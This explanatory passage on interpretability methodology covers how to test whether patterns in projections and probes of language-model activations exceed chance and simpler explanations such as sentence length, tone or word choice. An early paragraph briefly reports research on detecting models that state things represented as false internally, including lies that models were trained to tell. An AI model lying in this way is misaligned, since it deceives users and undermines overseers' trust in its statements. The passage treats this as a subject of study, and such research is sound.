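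A model could plausibly learn a truth direction because it helps predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reproduces such a direction in a one-layer toy model. In the training text, true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps the model predict what comes next. A direction learned this way could reflect how reliable the text is as much as whether each statement is true.

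It is well established that the truth of simple factual statements can be recovered from a direction in the activations of several families of open models. In suitable layers, the same direction usually works for negated statements too. No single direction has worked equally well for counting, arithmetic and different instructions. The evidence that models use such a direction is narrower, because Marks and Tegmark's interventions cover one kind of statement in LLaMA-2, and Poulis and colleagues did not intervene. All these models are older than the leading systems of 2026.

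Detecting lies is a further step, because a model can state something that is represented as false in its own vectors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science blog that simply asking a model whether its statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though the tests included lies the model had been trained to tell. A truth probe intended as a lie detector would have to improve on that score.

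## Checking a pattern against chance and simple baselines

People readily see patches and gradients in random colours, so before interpreting a coloured projection, an author needs to check that its pattern is stronger than chance would produce. The author also needs to check that something simpler than the claimed property, such as sentence length, doesn't explain the pattern.

### The lineup test

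*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed a test modelled on a police lineup. For a coloured projection, the test has three steps.

1. Leave the points where they are and reassign the scores to the sentences at random. Repeat this to get 19 plots with shuffled colours.
2. Insert the real plot at a random place among them.
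3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the real plot which of the 20 looks most different from the rest.

If the scores are unrelated to the positions, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20, so a correct choice is evidence of a relation at the usual 5% level. Nobody has to specify the pattern in advance, so one test covers patches, gradients and rings. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) presented the method to visualisation researchers as a safeguard against apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in noise. An author can take the test alone, but only once and only before seeing the real plot, because they would recognise it afterwards.

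The 20 plots must differ only in which score each point gets. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) criticises displays that give the real data a colour of its own, because viewers can then always tell it apart. Drawing order can also reveal the real plot if the data file is sorted by score, so the author should draw the points in random order.

With several viewers, Buja and colleagues use the binomial distribution. If two of five viewers pick the real plot out of 20, the probability of at least that many correct choices by chance is 0.023. This treats the viewers' choices as independent, but they are all looking at the same real plot. Suppose all five viewers have identical judgement. If they see the same 20 plots, the probability that they all pick the real one by chance is 1/20. If each sees 19 new shuffles, they all pick it only if it is the most unusual of 1 + 5 × 19 = 96 plots, which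 has probability 1/96. The binomial formula gives 0.05⁵ in both cases, about one in three million. Extra viewers can therefore add much less evidence than the formula implies, and each should see new shuffles.

Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) compared lineups with conventional tests in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) reports that viewers in that study detected the effect of a single variable about as often as a t-test did, and far more often when contaminated data broke the t-test's assumptions. In their own experiment, Li and colleagues found that conventional tests too often rejected models with only minor defects. Both studies used plots from regression analysis, so viewers might do better or worse with coloured maps of sentences. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis*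 (2021) also warns that a lineup's result depends on the viewer's visual skill, the design of the plot and whether the random plots are a sensible comparison.

A lineup result can be significant even when most viewers miss the real plot. In one lineup in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 10 of 68 viewers picked the real plot, compared with 3.4 expected by chance. If their choices were independent, the p-value would be 0.002. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) replaces the viewer with a program that scores each plot, and counts the real plot as different if it scores higher than all 19 others.

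### What shuffled colours can't rule out

If the scores helped to choose the axes, the shuffling has to come before that choice. Buja and colleagues show this with data from 72 patients, each with one of three types of leukaemia. They use 3,571 gene measurements per patient and the projection that best separates the types. They shuffled the types 19 times and found a new best projection each time. Most of these plots still showed separate groups, though the real plot separated them most clearly. If they had only recoloured the finished plot, the shuffled versions would have looked mixed, and the real one would have stood out even if the types had no relation to the genes.

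Li and colleagues mention researchers who published a projection of gene data and saw separate groups in it, although the groups did not differ. Slides published by CUSO (2015), a network of Swiss universities, use a lineup to question a similar plot of 48 wasps of four types, with 40 measurements per wasp. With nearly as many measurements as wasps, the best projection can separate even random groups.

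Shuffling also breaks every link between the scores and the sentences at once. If the real plot shows a clearer pattern than the shuffled ones, the scores are related to something in the vectors, but that could be fairness, pleasantness, topic or length.

A restricted shuffle can rule out one alternative explanation at a time. Suppose the fair sentences in a corpus tend to be short. An author can shuffle the fairness scores only among sentences of the same length, so that any pattern due to length appears in all 20 plots. A viewer can then pick the real plot more often than chance only if the scores are related to something besides length. This works only for properties the author has thought of and measured, and each group must contain enough sentences to shuffle.

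*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a restricted shuffle to test probes that predict whether patching in a hidden vector from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. As a control, the study trained other probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. On average, the probes trained on the true labels had an AUROC 0.284 higher than these controls for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

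### Measuring the pattern without a plot

A viewer can judge only what the projection kept. An author can look for the same pattern in the full vectors by predicting each sentence's score from the scores of its nearest neighbours, leaving out its own. In this made-up example, six sentences have fairness ratings from 1 to 7, and each sentence's predicted rating is the average of its two nearest neighbours' ratings.

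| Sentence | Nearest neighbours | Rating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 6 | 6 |
| B | A, C | 7 | 5.5 |
| C | A, B | 5 | 6.5 |
| D | E, F | 2 | 2 |
| E | D, F | 1 | 2.5 |
| F | D, E | 3 | 1.5 |

The squared errors add up to 9. Predicting the average rating of 4 for every sentence would give 28, so the neighbours account for 1 − 9/28, or 68%, of the variation.

Moran's I, a statistic that geographers use to test whether nearby places have similar values, measures the same thing on a scale like that of a correlation:

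I = (n/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢ²

Here n is the number of sentences and zᵢ is the rating of sentence i minus the average. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. I is positive if neighbours tend to have similar ratings and negative if they tend to have different ones. If ratings and vectors are unrelated, I averages −1/(n − 1), which is close to 0 for a large corpus.

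In the example, the values of z are 2, 3, 1, −2, −3 and −1. Each group of three contributes 2 × (2·3 + 2·1 + 3·1) = 22 to the sum over neighbours, so I = (6/12) × 44/28 = 0.79.

A permutation test shuffles the ratings and recalculates I. Here I depends only on which three ratings the first group receives, and there are 20 equally likely possibilities. The real arrangement and its mirror image both give 0.79, and no other arrangement gives as much. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, so even a perfect division of six sentences is weak evidence. With two groups of four, it would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

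For a larger corpus, the author draws B random shuffles. If m of them give an I at least as high as the real arrangement does, the p-value is (1 + m)/(B + 1). Adding 1 to both m and B counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so the p-value can't be zero. With 20 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

Such a test can detect a relation that the map doesn't show. In the earlier example of a property that t-SNE would mix up, about 60% of a sentence's nearest neighbours shared its fairness label. With labels of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, I is the share of matching neighbours minus the share of non-matching ones, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For 1,000 sentences with 20 neighbours each, shuffled labels would rarely give a value more than 0.03 from zero, so 0.2 would be clear evidence of a relation.

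Near-copies can make either measure misleading. If a corpus contains 50 versions of each template, a sentence's nearest neighbours are mostly other versions with the same score. The author should then look for neighbours only in other templates, and shuffle whole templates instead of single sentences. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) took a similar precaution when predicting where places are. Besides using a random split, he held out each of five continents in turn, because a random split tests only new places from familiar regions.

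Both measures describe how the vectors are organised. A probe can recover a score even when the score is unrelated to which sentences are neighbours, as with the truth coordinate that accounted for 1% of the variance.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

A probe's accuracy can reflect its own ability to memorise as well as what the vectors contain. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on a real task and a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In the real task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. A probe can learn this only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the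 control task the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network memorised random labels nearly as well. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

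The control needs adapting for sentences. If each sentence occurs once and gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of held-out sentences, so the control accuracy stays at chance and every probe looks selective. The random labels have to be assigned by a feature that recurs across sentences, such as the main verb. If a probe predicts random verb labels nearly as well as it predicts fairness, it may have learned little more than a list of fair and unfair verbs.

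A control task always gives a word the same label, whereas in the real task "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control, which makes it a poor imitation of language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe reached 74.48% on a control task, although other evidence in the study suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The study explains that random labels can be predictable from the vectors, so success on them isn't due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the vectors, which also takes into account how hard the labels are to learn.

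A probe trained on fairness ratings can be highly selective even if it detects pleasantness rather than fairness, because it would predict many of the ratings correctly and fail on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the target property, which is too strong for a property such as fairness.

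### Baselines for other explanations

To test a particular alternative explanation, an author repeats the analysis with something that has only the simpler property.

| Baseline | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Replace the chosen direction with random ones | Any direction would give the pattern |
| Untrained model | Repeat the analysis on a model with random weights | The pattern needs no training |
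| Word counts or static word vectors | Represent each sentence by its words, ignoring their order | The choice of words is enough |
| Sentence length | Predict the score from the number of tokens | The pattern follows length |
| Emotional tone | Predict the score from a sentiment rating | The pattern follows pleasantness |
| Matched pairs | Compare sentences that differ in one respect | Some other difference between the sentences matters |

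Random directions are the right comparison when the colours are computed from the plotted vectors. Fitz's fairness map, coloured by the fairness score, would stand out among any copies with shuffled colours, but a random direction used as both lens and colour would produce a similar gradient.

When the scores come from people, random directions are a weak baseline, for the same reason that random shifts are a weak baseline for interventions. Directions made from randomly chosen phrases are a stricter baseline. In the study of BERT's moral direction, two of the three lists of random verbs produced directions that agreed fairly well with human ratings.

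### How much an untrained model encodes

An untrained model can retain a lot of information about a sentence. It gives each token a fixed random vector, and random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their average therefore works like a compressed word count, so two sentences that share many words have similar averages. Layers with random weights distort this information but don't necessarily remove it. If positive reviews often contain "excellent", a probe can learn to recognise them from an untrained model's vectors.

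*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares BERT with 100 copies with random weights. Linear probes used each layer's averaged token vectors to predict whether each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the untrained copies. The advantage of training grew in the later layers, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from training, but a comparison with guessing alone would have greatly overstated that benefit.

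The same study predicted the coordinates of places from the hidden vectors of Pythia-160M. Here the copies kept the trained token vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and the vectors after the last random layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant at the end of the model. An author therefore has to state which parts of the untrained model were random, because comparison with a fully random model tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained token vectors tests what the layers add to them.

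In *SAEBench* (2025), probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained model and 84% on an untrained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds a similar problem with features that a program extracts from hidden vectors and describes in words. The descriptions were scored on how well they fit the features. Across Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to those for a control meant to score at chance.

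### What the words alone can predict

Static word vectors are a stronger baseline than an untrained model because they contain what text statistics show about each word. They still ignore word order and context. The fairness scores built from such vectors already suggested that much of the signal could come from words alone. Barenholtz tested this for four published claims about language models by repeating the original analyses with averages of static vectors.

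- For 39,585 places, the static vectors accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude.
- For 37,539 historical figures, they accounted for 42% to 57% of the variation in the year of death.
- They separated sentences describing pain from matched controls, such as sentences about fear, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88.
- They distinguished twelve emotions in short stories with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, although the stories never named the emotion.

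The last result shows that removing obvious keywords doesn't rule out an explanation based on words. Stories about grief share much of their vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears.

The language models still did better, with Llama-2 accounting for up to 91% of the variation in the released data. Barenholtz traced most of the advantage to placing people in the right century and places in the right country. He subtracted the average for each century or country from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. Neither kind of vector ordered the items well within these groups. An author could test a fairness map the same way by subtracting each topic's average score. If the correlation disappears, the map shows that some topics involve more unfairness than others, but not that the vectors distinguish fair from unfair acts within a topic.

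The models also had an advantage because two people who share a name get the same average of word vectors. Barenholtz therefore tried static vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on the year of death.

If static vectors predict as well as a language model's representations, successful prediction is not evidence that the model has a richer representation, since static vectors involve no processing of context. The model could still have one, and Barenholtz notes that his comparison doesn't address evidence from interventions.

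### Length, tone and matched sentences

A partial correlation estimates how strongly the scores and positions would be related among sentences of equal length or tone. Let r_sp be the correlation of score and position, r_st that of score and tone, and r_pt that of position and tone. The partial correlation is

(r_sp − r_st · r_pt) / √((1 − r_st²)(1 − r_pt²)).

Suppose fairness ratings correlate at 0.6 with position on the plot and at 0.7 with tone, and position correlates at 0.8 with tone. The partial correlation between fairness and position, controlling for tone, is then (0.6 − 0.56)/√(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.09, so tone accounts for nearly all of the apparent fairness pattern. If the tone scores are inaccurate, however, the formula removes too little of tone's effect, and a correlation may remain even if tone explains the whole pattern.

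Carefully matched sentences avoid this problem. Consider a set of four:

| | guilty man | innocent man |
|---|---|---|
| **The court jailed the …** | fair | unfair |
| **The court freed the …** | unfair | fair |

Together, the two fair sentences contain exactly the same words as the two unfair ones. Any score that adds up a value for each word gives both pairs the same total, whether it measures tone, length or the position of an averaged word vector along some direction. If a model's embeddings place the fair pair further along a direction, the difference must come from how the words combine.

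One such set proves little, but the probability that the fair pair would have the higher total in at least 15 of 20 independent sets by chance is about 0.02. Text probability could still explain such a result, because people probably write more often about jailing the guilty than about jailing the innocent. The author should therefore check the probability the model assigns to each sentence, as in the study of true and false statements.

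### Choosing among 1,600 pictures

Each of these tests assumes that the author planned only one picture. An author who tries 5 projection settings, 10 random seeds and 32 layers has 1,600 pictures to choose from. If 5% of pictures look meaningful when the scores are unrelated to the vectors, about 80 will do so by chance, and the author can publish the best one. Even with 14 independent pictures, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

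The 1,600 pictures aren't independent, because they show the same sentences and many have similar layouts. The average number of false alarms is still 80, but some sets of scores produce very few and others produce hundreds. So a pattern that appears under all ten seeds could still be a chance feature of this set of sentences.

The actual false-alarm rate may also be higher than 5%. Buja and colleagues propose measuring it with a procedure called the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. An analyst looks at a series of plots made from random data, without knowing whether the real plot is among them, and reports any patterns. Someone who sees a pattern in 30% of random plots would find about 480 of the 1,600 pictures meaningful.

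*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a well-known 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces this error with an untrained BERT and 300 film-review sentences. It tests every principal component in every layer for a correlation with sentiment and finds scattered significant results.

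The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, settings and seed before seeing any results. Barenholtz did this for some analyses by fixing the layer at 60% of the model's depth. For others, he chose the layer using part of the training data and evaluated it on separate test data. An author who wants to explore can try different layers, settings and seeds on half of the sentences, then test the one chosen picture on the other half.

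If the author has already made the choice, a permutation test can account for it. The author measures the strength of the pattern in all 1,600 pictures and records the highest value. The author then shuffles the scores 99 times, each time using the same shuffled scores in every picture and recording the highest value. The original maximum is significant at the 5% level if at most four of the shuffled maxima are at least as high. If the projection doesn't use the scores, shuffling them doesn't change the layouts, so the author doesn't have to run t-SNE again.

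Measuring Moran's I in the full vectors reduces the average number of false alarms from 80 to 1.6, because projection settings and seeds no longer matter and only the 32 layers are left to test. Publishing all the pictures as thumbnails, or a histogram of the measured values, lets readers see whether the chosen picture is typical.

### What to report

An author should give at least the following details with a coloured projection:

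- **Data:** the number and source of the sentences, how the author selected them, and how many share a template or topic.
- **Model and layer:** the exact model version, the layer, the pooling rule, and any centring or normalisation.
- **Projection:** the method, settings, starting layout and seed, and how many other versions the author tried.
- **Colour:** the source of the scores, whether their calculation used the plotted vectors, and the limits of the colour scale.
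- **Baselines:** the same measure for shuffled scores, an untrained model, averaged word vectors, length and tone.
- **Held-out results:** the strength of the pattern, with a margin of error, in sentences that played no part in any of these choices.
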